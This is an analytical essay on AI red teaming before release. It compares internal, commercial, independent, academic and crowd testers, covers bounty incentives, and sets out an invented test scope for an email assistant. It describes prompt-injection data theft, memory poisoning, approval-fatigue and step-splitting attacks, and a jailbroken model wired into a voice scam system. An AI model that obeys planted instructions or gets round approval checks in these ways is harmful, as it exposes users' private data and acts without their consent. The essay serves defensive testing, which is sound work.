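# Red-teaming AI systems before release: how company and commercial testing differs from academic evaluation

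## What AI red teaming is and how it differs from academic evaluation

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail in order to learn how it fails. A tester may attack the system as a criminal would, or use it as a confused or distressed person might, then record what went wrong so that the developer can fix the fault or take it into account before release. Companies that build AI systems do this with their own staff and with paid outside firms. Nonprofits, government institutes, universities and crowds of volunteers also do it, for different reasons and under different conditions. Academic evaluation aims to produce results that can be published and compared. Researchers typically use shared datasets, state their methods and test models that anyone can obtain.

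Company and commercial testers use many of the same techniques as academics, and the transcript of a single attack could come from either group. The differences are mostly in who asked for the test, how long the tester had, which version of the system the tester saw and what happened to the result afterwards.

### Origins in war games and computer security

Red teaming began as a military practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the United States, the practice took shape during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the colour to the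 Soviets instead of the Prussians.

The Defense Science Board advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its 2003 report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, defines a red team by its function, which is to challenge the plans, programmes and assumptions of the organisation that sets it up. A red team can do this by playing the enemy, for example by breaking into a computer system. It can also act as devil's advocate or supply judgment from outside the normal chain of command.

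The Board thought the Pentagon's record with red teams was "mixed at best", and the failures it listed could also happen at an AI company today. The bureaucracy "captures" the team, or the team works out what its sponsor would like to hear. Other teams are too far from the decision for anyone to act on their work, or they leak their findings and lose the trust of the people who decide. One of the Board's examples is the war game that the Japanese navy held in May 1942 to test its plan for Midway. The presiding admiral set aside umpires' rulings that went against his own side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, and got a vague answer. The exercise had exposed the plan's decisive weakness, but nobody prepared a better answer, and enemy carriers did appear there in the battle.

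The Board's best counterexample is a US Navy programme that has looked for weaknesses in the country's missile submarines since the early 1970s. The Board says the effort has lasted partly because it has access to the details of its target, freedom to criticise, and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management.

Red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified systems. The term has a fairly settled meaning in that field. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) defines it chiefly by the emulation of a realistic adversary. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a related distinction from the older literature between penetration testers, who actively look for vulnerabilities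 in a system, and red teams, which model an adversary and map the vulnerabilities as that adversary would see them.

The meaning of "red teaming" is "fuzzier" in AI, according to *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AI red teaming is older than ChatGPT. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, points to a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems that Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and eleven partners published in October 2020. But the term spread after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and its meaning loosened. Drawing on 26 interviews and visits to three public events, Singh and colleagues describe the usual exercise in four steps: gathering critical thinkers, giving them access to the system, asking them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analysing the results. Drawing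 out this behaviour mostly means prompting, in which a tester or a program sends the model an input, looks at the answer and adjusts the next input. People call these inputs "attacks" and the work "adversarial" whether the concern is a malicious person or only unusual conditions.

US policy used the broad sense of the term. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described AI red teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities", including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. Gillespie and colleagues note that the government has since rescinded the order, but writers on the subject still quote its definition. The broad definition seems reasonable, since a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a suicidal user has failed whether or not anyone attacked it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming has become narrow in another way, because red teams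 once questioned plans before anyone carried them out, and AI companies now mostly use them to probe existing models.

### Benchmarks and capability evaluations

AI red teaming and academic evaluation are related activities that often go by the same name. To see how they differ, suppose a company is about to release an email assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarises it, drafts replies and, with permission, sends them.

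A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For the assistant, it might consist of 500 emails containing prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads and may follow. If the assistant obeys 15 of the 500, it scores 3 per cent, which the company can compare with the score of last month's version or a competitor's product. But the company can infer very little from that score about how the assistant would handle a new email by someone who has spent a week studying how it goes wrong, which is the kind of email a red team writes. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red teamers likewise say they aim to go beyond model-level benchmarks by emulating real attacks on whole systems.

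Red teaming also produces a different kind of evidence from academic evaluation. One success by a red team proves that a failure exists, but not how common it is. If a red team finds no failures, that shows little unless one knows who was on the team, what they could see and how hard they tried.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, as opposed to how someone can make it fail. For example, it might test whether the model underneath the assistant can write fraudulent letters good enough to fool a finance department. A model that refuses to write the letters may still be able to, so capability evaluators often want a version without safeguards, whereas a red team testing the safeguards needs them switched on.

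In practice, "red teaming" can refer to both attacks on a model and evaluations of its dangerous capabilities. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, includes the identification of "harmful capabilities" in its definition. *Three Distinct Categories of AI Red Teaming*, from HiddenLayer, a firm that sells such tests, uses the term for both attacks on a client's deployed model and evaluations of dangerous capabilities at the leading laboratories, but puts them in separate categories. Separating them seems sensible. A jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, matters more if the model can produce something dangerous. A developer needs to know both whether a model can be jailbroken and whether it has dangerous capabilities, and if a report mixes the two, readers can't tell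 which one the testers established.

### One product in the hands of five testers

The email assistant would get a different examination from each kind of tester.

The company's internal red team would start from the product. It would check whether a stranger's email can make the assistant forward the user's other messages, and what the assistant drafts for a user who is being blackmailed. The team would test each new build, with knowledge of the filters and of how the software assembles an inbox for the model. It would stop at the launch date, or earlier if no serious faults remained unresolved, and give colleagues a list of faults ranked by severity. Sinha and colleagues point out that a small code change often fixes an ordinary security hole, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so the engineers may have to limit what the assistant can do. Gillespie and colleagues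 observe that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, or to raise concerns in public without breaching a confidentiality agreement.

A commercial red team is an outside firm or contractor that the developer or deployer pays. The work would begin with a contract. The client might ask whether an outsider can extract private data through the assistant, provide a release candidate and some test accounts, and pay for ten working days. The work ends when that time runs out. The client receives a confidential report with the findings, some evidence for each and advice on fixes, and decides alone who else reads it. Smaller companies that cannot afford their own team are natural customers.

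An independent evaluator, usually a nonprofit or a government institute, is not in the business of selling testing to the developer. It might have little interest in the inbox and would more likely examine the underlying model, for example to find out whether someone could use it to run fraud against thousands of people at once, or whether it takes serious actions that nobody authorised. It would ask for a late checkpoint (a saved version of the model from near the end of training), perhaps with some safeguards off, and would test until it could support a judgment or the developer's access window closed. Its report goes to the developer, and a government or the public often sees some version of it.

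Academics would study email assistants in general, asking how often they follow hidden instructions and whether one defence works better than another. A university group would probably have no access to this assistant before launch, so it would build a simulated inbox and test several public models in it. The group would stop when it had enough trials for a fair comparison, or when a conference deadline arrived, and would produce a paper with data and code. By then the company may have replaced the version of the assistant most similar to what the group tested.

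A public or crowd exercise puts the assistant before many people for a short time each. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers tried to draw harmful content from large language models. Gillespie and colleagues report that the organisers lowered the technical barriers enough for novices and even children to take part. Other exercises hire crowdworkers online. The organisers would give each person a test account and a loose instruction, stop when the session ended, and hand over many unsorted transcripts. These might include failures in languages or family situations that no specialist had thought of. Singh and colleagues value such events partly as public education, but complain that the public gets to judge only systems that companies have already built.

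Suppose the assistant has a serious flaw that appears only when its software merges two messages from the same thread into one summary. The internal team might well find it, because its members know about the merging. A commercial team could find it if the contract covered threads and the ten days were enough. The academic group would miss it, because its simulated inbox has no such software. But it might establish that the underlying weakness affects every model on the market, which nobody on the internal team had the time or mandate to check.

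Put side by side, the five kinds of tester differ roughly as follows.

| | Internal red team | Commercial red team | Independent evaluator | Academic group | Public or crowd exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults to fix before release | Give a client findings it can act on | Judge a serious risk | Produce general, comparable knowledge | Widen the range of testers; educate |
| Target | The product, build after build | The version named in the contract | Usually the underlying model, near release | Public models, often several | A working model behind a simple interface |
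| Threat model | Specific to the product | Agreed with the client | Severe harms | Simplified so that others can repeat the test | Loose, or set by the challenge |
| Time | Until launch | Paid days | The window the developer grants | Months, up to a conference deadline | Often under an hour per task |
| Access | Broad, sometimes with internals | Whatever the contract grants | Negotiated, sometimes without safeguards | Public interface, or full access to open models | Outputs only |
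| Stopping rule | Launch date, or no serious fault open | End of the budget | Enough evidence, or end of access | Enough trials for the comparison | End of the session |
| Measure | Severity of open faults | Ranked findings | Evidence for or against a stated risk | Attack success rate: the share of attempts that succeed | Number and variety of failures |
| Publication | Little, often a summary | The client decides | Report to the developer, often a public version | Paper, data and code | Event report, sometimes a dataset |
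| Reward | Salary | Fee and repeat business | Grants or public funds; reputation | Publications and citations | Prizes, hourly pay or curiosity |

These are tendencies, and exceptions are easy to find. Company researchers also publish. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from an early exercise with crowdworkers, and Gillespie and colleagues wrote their critique of red-teaming labour as employees of Microsoft Research. Academics also take company contracts and grants. The Carnegie Mellon survey by Feffer and colleagues acknowledges support from Amazon, JP Morgan Chase and the consultancy PwC, among others. A professor who tests a model under contract in the weeks before launch is working as a commercial red teamer for that engagement, so it makes sense to judge the results as those of a commercial test.

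### Feffer and colleagues on "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues made the best-known attempt to compare industry practice with the research literature, though their evidence is now mostly of historical interest. They gathered what companies and organisers had published about six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two generations of Claude, and the DEF CON event. They then sorted 104 research papers by type of risk and method of attack.

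The six exercises differed in almost every way. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Anthropic had one narrow target in national security, but more often organisers asked testers to find "harmful" behaviour in general. A vague brief did not always produce the variety organisers hoped for, because some testers who were short of time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two of the expert exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour testers found, and none led to a complete account of what the work cost.

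The papers varied at least as much. Sixty-nine of the 104 dealt only with what the survey calls dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Nineteen dealt only with risks that nearly everyone would consider unacceptable, such as leaks of private data. Some authors assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the training data. Most papers concentrated on the threat and the method and reported less about who the testers were or what resources they used, which are among the first things a company has to settle.

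All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. But the survey could draw only on public reports, and a company that shelves a model after a bad test has little reason to publish a report. Even without that bias, six cases from the first years of the practice could not show how often testing stops a release.

When Feffer and colleagues warn of "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much, they object to the use of "red teaming" as a catch-all answer to regulators rather than to the practice itself. They grant that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, and they report that in all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But if nobody has to state what the testers tried, what they left out and what changed afterwards,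 a company can reassure people by saying "we red-teamed the model" without committing itself to anything. To address this, they propose a set of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, beginning with which version of the system is being tested and for which threat.

A year later, Sinha and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, compared the stages of an engagement described in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the parties agree on scope, rules and targets, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are a poor guide to what company teams do, since scoping happens in meetings and contracts that are rarely published. But newcomers to the field have to learn from these papers, which offer little help on how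 to choose a target.

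## Deciding what to test

A red team doesn't have time to attack everything, so its findings depend heavily on what it chooses to test. Academics usually choose targets differently from Microsoft's AI red team, which describes its approach in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

### Working back from the harm

Microsoft's team describes every failure in five parts. The system is the model or product under test. The actor is the person the tester imitates, who might be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions. The techniques are how the actor produces the failure, the weakness is the fault that lets them work, and the impact is the harm that follows. The impact comes last in a real attack, but the team starts planning from it. It thinks testers who begin with a harm are more likely to find problems that matter in the real world than testers who begin with an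 attack.

The team's own illustration is close to the email assistant of the previous section. It imagines a copilot, Microsoft's word for an AI assistant built into other software, that summarises a user's emails. Planning backwards from the harm would go roughly like this:

1. **Impact.** The user clicks a malicious link in a summary, and the attacker steals data or installs malware.
2. **System.** The test has to cover everything between the arrival of the email and the click, including the software that fetches messages, the model, and the screen that shows the summary.
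3. **Actor.** A scammer can send the user an email but has no other access.
4. **Techniques.** The scammer hides a prompt injection in the email.
5. **Weakness.** Language models often struggle to distinguish their developer's instructions from text that they are only supposed to read.

Planning in this direction can also reveal a second route to the same harm. If the interface makes every web address in a summary clickable, that is also a fault, and engineers can fix it without changing the model.

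To work out which impacts are possible, the team asks what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may be unable to read base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, so there is little point in testing it with instructions hidden in base64. A larger model might read and follow them. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. The same model can do far more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write fiction. In its summary of the paper, Microsoft adds that business users face different risks from consumers and need a different test.

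Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. The paper shows the split by product type only as a chart, but SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the figures as 45 per cent apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots. So about three-quarters of the products were more than a model alone.

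The pace has increased since then. The news site DIGIT reports 67 operations for 2024, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives more than 100 for 2025. The same report counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods differ, and one operation can cover several products, but the red team has probably attacked only a small share of what Microsoft releases. Someone therefore has to decide which products to red-team, and the team's published method mostly covers what to do after that decision.

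### Two cases that a model benchmark would miss

One of the paper's five case studies concerns an application that used generative AI to process video. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software, which had a known type of flaw called server-side request forgery. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the company's server send requests on their behalf. This could have given them access to internal resources and higher privileges. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

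A model benchmark would never have tested this component, and the server would have been open to attack even if the model had refused every harmful request. An ordinary security review could also have found the flaw, so the case is better evidence for testing the whole product than for the value of specialist AI red-teaming skills.

In another case, the testers played distressed chatbot users. One had lost a loved one, another wanted mental health advice, and a third expressed an intention to self-harm. The testers held multi-turn conversations because a reply that is acceptable on its own may be bad given what the user has already disclosed. The team was also working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. The guidelines would describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and rank the possible harms to the user by severity.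 The paper describes how the team set up this work but gives no results.

Microsoft's team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. The team complains that most safety research assumes an attacker.

A benchmark might be able to catch this failure. One made of single questions would miss it, but researchers can write a fixed set of longer conversations. A specialist would still have to judge many of the replies, and the set would cover only the kinds of distress the researchers had thought of.

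### Why Microsoft separates red teaming from benchmarking

The team's first reason is that benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. It built its own test to find out whether a new model could help run scams. It jailbroke the model and connected it to speech software, creating a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The second reason is that no single set of benchmarks can establish that a system is safe, because the danger depends on where people use it.

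Microsoft's red team accepts that benchmarks take much less human work than red-teaming. It sees the two as complementary, since a new benchmark can test for a harm that a red team discovers. Partner teams at Microsoft run the standard safety benchmarks.

The distinction between the two is less clear in practice. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the red team wrote prompts that didn't specify people's gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the results by hand. This was a small measurement with a fixed set of items, which an academic might well have done too.

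All of this is a company's account of its own work. The team picked five cases from more than 80 operations, and an outsider can't tell how typical they are or what the team missed. The paper makes a good argument for planning from impact, but it relies on the team's experience and doesn't compare the approach with any other way of choosing targets.

### How academics choose

An academic group needs a new result that other researchers can check. The easiest way to get one is to reuse a dataset from earlier papers, keep its categories of harm, and show that a new attack succeeds more often. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets to study how people make these choices.

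They searched two sites where researchers share datasets and code, and found 107 suitable candidates. They ranked the candidates by downloads, citations and similar signs of influence, and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted, twelve had created a dataset and ten had reused one. Fifteen were PhD students, and all 22 had a background in computer science. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search problem. There are more possible prompts than anyone could try, so the task is to find many successful attacks that differ from one another, with a reasonable amount of resources. This is a sensible way to set up a research problem, but it doesn't help much in deciding which successful attacks matter. The other two treated red teaming as detecting bad content, such as hate speech.

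People who reused a dataset often did so because few were available, or because earlier papers had used it and they wanted a fair comparison. They usually adopted its definition of harm too, and rarely challenged it. Some used AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings, and others used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. One interviewee found that many of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of each other. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because he disagreed with the labels.

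Nineteen of the 22 interviewees studied only single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one answer. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to overlook the setting, the course of a conversation and the particular user, and that they often don't specify who is at risk. One exception was an interviewee who began, much as Microsoft does, by asking what the application was for, because an insurance company's customer service agent needs different test data from other systems.

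Researchers have good reason to reuse datasets. If every group wrote its own list of harms to test, nobody could tell whether a new attack was better or the new questions were easier. But when a popular dataset has a gap, the papers that build on it have the same gap.

The study is weak evidence about companies. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited agreed to take part. The researchers also excluded work on images, security exploits and code generation, so they were unlikely to recruit anyone who looks for flaws like the one in the video application. Their findings describe people who publish text datasets, mostly students, and a company team with private tests could easily work differently.

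### The charge that red teaming has narrowed to models

Majumdar and colleagues similarly criticise the whole field of AI red teaming for looking for flaws in models while neglecting the products, organisations and people around them. They propose work at two levels. Model-level red teaming would look for the model's limits and faults. System-level red teaming would follow a product through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might be worse off if the product succeeds. At retirement, it would ask what happens to stored data and to the people who relied on the system.

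Microsoft's record only partly fits this description. Its team tests mostly products, and Majumdar and colleagues even cite Microsoft's paper in support of their complaint, since it also warns against testing models in isolation. But in four of the paper's five cases, the team locates the weakness in the model, either in its safety training or in its bias. The exception is the video application, where the flaw was in the surrounding software. Five selected cases can't show how the team divides its time, but they suggest that even a team with a broad remit has plenty of work to do on the model.

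Newer evidence from Microsoft supports testing whole systems, especially agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of engagements by Microsoft's red team to add seven kinds of failure to a list the team first published in April 2025. Testers most consistently exploited the human approval step, where a person has to agree before the agent acts. Some wore users down with repeated requests, and others split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. The team warns that evaluating the model alone will not reveal several of these failures, including attacks in which something planted early in a session distorts what the agent does later. The team gives no counts, only descriptions such as "very high frequency".

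The complaint about timing is harder to answer. In all five of Microsoft's cases, the testers examined something already built, and none of the cases covers whether the company should have built it. Other people at Microsoft may ask that question. In its 2026 transparency report, the company counts more than 450 reviews in a year of what it calls "Sensitive Uses", over 30 per cent of them related to agents, and presents these reviews as a way to bring in expertise earlier in development. It seems reasonable to give this job to someone other than the red team, provided the reviewers can stop a project, but the number of reviews doesn't show how often they did.

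Majumdar and colleagues base their argument on history and other people's research, and did not count red-teaming engagements themselves. So their criticism applies better to much of the published academic work than to Microsoft's, and nobody knows how well it applies to company testing in general.

### Which harms developers and outsiders cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined what people report about their evaluations, though not how well they test. It covered 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. Each report was scored on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Scores ranged from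 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the evaluators had done.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of this large gap comes from the way the researchers collected their sources. They found outside studies by searching for each subject, so they included a paper on bias because it evaluated bias. They included a developer's report because a model had come out, and scored it zero for every subject it left out.

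The differences between subjects are more useful for choosing what to test. Developers and outsiders both reported most consistently on sensitive content. Developers scored much lower on privacy. OpenAI averaged 1.29 for sensitive content and 0.47 for privacy, and Anthropic averaged 1.33 and 0.11. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined unevenly since the early releases. The average score for bias, for example, rose from 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 for those released in the third.

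Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and their answers suggest why. Toxic output embarrasses a company, so corporate risk management already covers it. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. These motives are consistent with the scores, but ten interviews can't establish how common they are.

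Outside evaluators fill some of the gaps, especially on bias and unequal performance. But they concentrate on popular models, and they can do little to evaluate working conditions or energy use unless the developer discloses the underlying facts. The study also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because those deal with subjects such as biological weapons, so it can't show that developers neglect harms in general. Red-teaming would also reveal little about several of the seven subjects, such as energy use. For an email product, though, the low scores for privacy are a reason not to assume that the model's developer has already tested for privacy problems.

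### A scope for the email assistant

The scope below, an invented example for the company's own red team, applies Microsoft's order of planning to the email assistant. Memory, the information the assistant keeps from one session to the next, also belongs in the scope because the April 2025 version of Microsoft's list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, contains a case study of an attack on an email assistant through its memory. A list of banned words would catch almost none of these failures, though it would be quicker to write.

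Testers examine the release candidate as customers will receive it, including its filters, memory, attachment reader and approval screen. They use accounts filled with invented mail.

The release decision depends on whether a stranger or an ordinary mistake can make the assistant disclose private mail, act without real consent, or put a vulnerable user in danger.

| Impact | Actor | Techniques, by type | Where the weakness may lie | What counts as a failure |
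|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail reaches a stranger | Anyone who can send the user an email | Instructions hidden in a message, an attachment or several parts of a thread | The model; the software that merges messages | Any private test message leaves the account without the user's consent |
| The assistant sends something the user did not intend | A stranger, or someone already in the thread | Repeated approval requests; a harmful action split into harmless-looking steps | The approval screen; the rules on when to ask | The action differs from what the user thought they had approved |
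| A planted instruction affects later sessions | A stranger who gets one message read | Content meant to enter the assistant's memory | The rules on what the memory may store | The assistant still follows the instruction in a new session |
| A user in trouble gets dangerous help | A user facing blackmail or thinking of self-harm | Ordinary conversations of several turns | Safety training; missing referrals to human help | A specialist judges that the draft or advice could make the situation worse |
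| An outsider reaches the company's servers | An attacker with a test account | Standard security tests of attachments and outdated components | Ordinary software | Access to anything outside the test account |

Testers also record any internal details the assistant reveals, such as the names of its tools. These details may do little harm by themselves, but Microsoft's team found that many of its most damaging attacks on agents started from them.

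**Left out, and why**

- *Help with weapons.* An inbox adds little to this risk, which depends mostly on the underlying model. The company asks the model's developer for its test results and records whether it received them.
- *Attacks through images of a screen, and false claims made by other agents.* The assistant doesn't operate a screen or take orders from other agents. If a later version does, the scope has to change.
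- *Third-party plugins.* The launch version accepts none.
- *Worse drafts for people who write in a dialect.* Finding this out takes a comparison across many users, which the company's evaluation team will run. The red team passes on any examples that it notices.
- *Languages other than English and Spanish.* The team has no qualified testers for them. The risk may be just as high, so the company should either find testers or launch in two languages.
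- *Tampering with the model's training data.* The company buys the model and can't inspect the data. Nobody on the project has checked this risk, and the person who approves the release needs to know that.
- *Whether software should send email on a person's behalf at all.* The product review settled this before development began. If the testers find that users approve almost anything put in front of them, they can ask the reviewers to reopen the question.

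## Who pays the testers and what the payment rewards

Different testers given the same scope can produce different findings, partly because they are paid in different ways. There is little direct evidence on how pay affects AI testers, and there seems to be no published experiment that varied it. Most of the case therefore rests on reasoning about what each payment arrangement rewards, supported by a few public examples and one experiment on pollution auditors in India.

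| Payment | Who pays | What earns the money | What it encourages | What it gives little reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | The developer | Continued employment | Testing build after build and checking fixes | Report faults that delay a launch |
| Fixed-fee contract | The developer or deployer | Delivery of the agreed report | Finishing on time with a respectable list of findings | Follow a lead after the paid days run out |
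| Hourly or per-task crowd work | The organiser | Completed sessions | Quick, easy failures | Try slow attacks or take careful notes |
| Bounty | Usually the developer | The first valid report of a listed fault | Faults that the tester expects to find cheaply | Look for faults that aren't on the list |
| Grant or public money | A foundation or government | Work that fits the funder's priorities | Long projects on severe risks | Test ordinary product faults |
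| Academic publication | Universities and research funders | Papers that reviewers accept | New attacks with high success rates | Repeat old tests or report failed attacks |

### Salaries, contracts and hourly work

Salaried testers get the same pay whether they find one fault in a week or ten, so they can spend the week on a fault that is difficult to find, wait for the engineers to fix it and then attack the fix. But many employees of AI companies also own shares or options. A finding that delays a launch may cost them money, and it makes more work for colleagues whose goodwill they need.

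A contractor on a fixed fee makes less profit if testing runs over. Suppose a firm agrees to test an email assistant for ten days, and on the ninth a tester notices something odd about the way the software merges two messages. Finding out what it means would take another four days, which the firm would have to pay for itself. It will probably write "further testing recommended" and move on to the next client. The company that hired it could avoid this by holding back part of the budget and paying a daily rate for leads that both sides think are worth following.

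The advantage of a fixed fee is that the tester earns the same whatever the result. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, generally asks for a fair market fee and refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome. It also turns down separate grants and investments from the companies it evaluates, and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

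Crowdworkers usually earn money by the task, which rewards speed, or by the hour. Hourly pay removes the pressure to hurry, but a worker who sends forty lazy prompts earns as much as one who spends the hour on a single promising conversation. A bonus for each success might strengthen the tendency, noted by Feffer and colleagues, to pursue easy harms, because workers could collect it repeatedly for slight variations on one trick. Organisers can limit the bonus to failures that nobody else has reported, much like a bounty.

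### What a bounty is worth to a tester

Bounties pay only for results. The developer gets the unsuccessful hours free, and the testers take the risk of earning nothing.

In a hypothetical example, one company offers $25,000 for an attack that defeats all of a model's safeguards, and a tester thinks 50 hours of work would give her a 1 per cent chance of finding one. Her expected payment is $250, or $5 an hour. Another company pays $500 for a smaller fault, and she thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of finding one in 5 hours. Her expected payment there is $300, or $60 an hour. If she needs the money, she will look for the smaller fault, even if the attack that defeats all the safeguards could get somebody killed.

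To match $60 an hour, the first company would have to raise its prize to $300,000 or her chance of success to 12 per cent, perhaps by giving her better access. But a specialist with a 20 per cent chance can expect $100 an hour from the original prize. So a large prize mostly attracts people who already have an attack in mind, along with some who enjoy the work or want the reputation. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of the model's safety unless the company also reports how many capable people tried and for how long.

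Some AI companies offer bounties for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for one that beat safeguards it had not yet released. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get its ChatGPT agent through ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that managed all ten with several different jailbreaks. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, which opened in April 2026, kept the $25,000 prize but used five questions. Only the first winner gets the full amount, so each capable rival lowers a tester's expected pay. OpenAI may reward partial success at its discretion, but testers can't count on it.

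For a week in February 2025, Anthropic ran a public contest to break a new set of safeguards in eight stages. By its count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four who got through every stage, and the other 335 earned nothing. The payout averages about $15 an hour across all participants. The total was less than many firms would charge for a much smaller team of professionals.

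Other programmes are closer to the second offer. Google's AI bounty, which began in October 2025, bases rewards on the kind of fault and the importance of the product. It pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for an attack that makes a major product take an action the user didn't authorise, but it doesn't pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, pays for prompt injections that hijack an agent at least half the time.

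These rules would work better for some parts of the email assistant's scope than for others. A bounty hunter would have good reason to look for a hidden instruction that forwards private mail. She would have less reason to report one that works one time in ten, although that rate would be high enough for a criminal who sends it to 50,000 people. She would have no reason to spend an afternoon finding out how the assistant answers someone who is being blackmailed, so the company needs to pay for that testing in some other way.

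### Grants and academic papers

Testers funded by grants don't have to follow the developer's launch schedule, but the funder still influences what they test. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited research on capability evaluations because it thought the existing ones were inadequate. It wanted tests that measured abilities relevant to catastrophic risks and were too hard for improving models to master soon. An applicant would do better to propose testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons than whether it gives bad advice to a grieving customer.

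A few funders also provide a large share of the money. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress. Its *Funders* lists a general grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after one of $8.5 million in April 2025. Grants of that size let an organisation hire people for years and ignore developers' preferences about what it measures, but they also make the foundation's preferences hard to ignore. Government institutes depend similarly on ministers and budgets.

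Academics need reviewers to accept their papers, and a reviewer is more likely to accept a new attack than the fifth careful test of an old one, although a company deciding whether a fix works may need the fifth test more. High success rates also make a better paper. Researchers can get them by finding a stronger attack, but also by choosing an easy target, a lenient grader or the best of many settings. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) found that common ways of grading jailbreaks greatly overstated how well they worked compared with human judgment. The overstatement need not have been deliberate. A researcher whose grader was too strict would have had more trouble publishing, so published errors would tend to overstate success.

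A third distortion arises because academics tend to test the systems that are easiest to access. An academic can download an open model, attack it thousands of times and let others repeat the experiment. Getting permission to test a company's unreleased agent could take longer than the project itself, and the company might not let her publish. Choosing the open model is reasonable for each researcher, but it leaves companies with many papers on attacks against bare models and few on products like their own.

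A professor can usually publish an embarrassing result about a public model without losing her salary, a freedom that a contractor may lack. Publishing it may even help her career.

### Firms that gain from finding less, and firms that gain from finding more

Commercial testers have two conflicts of interest, which bias their results in opposite directions.

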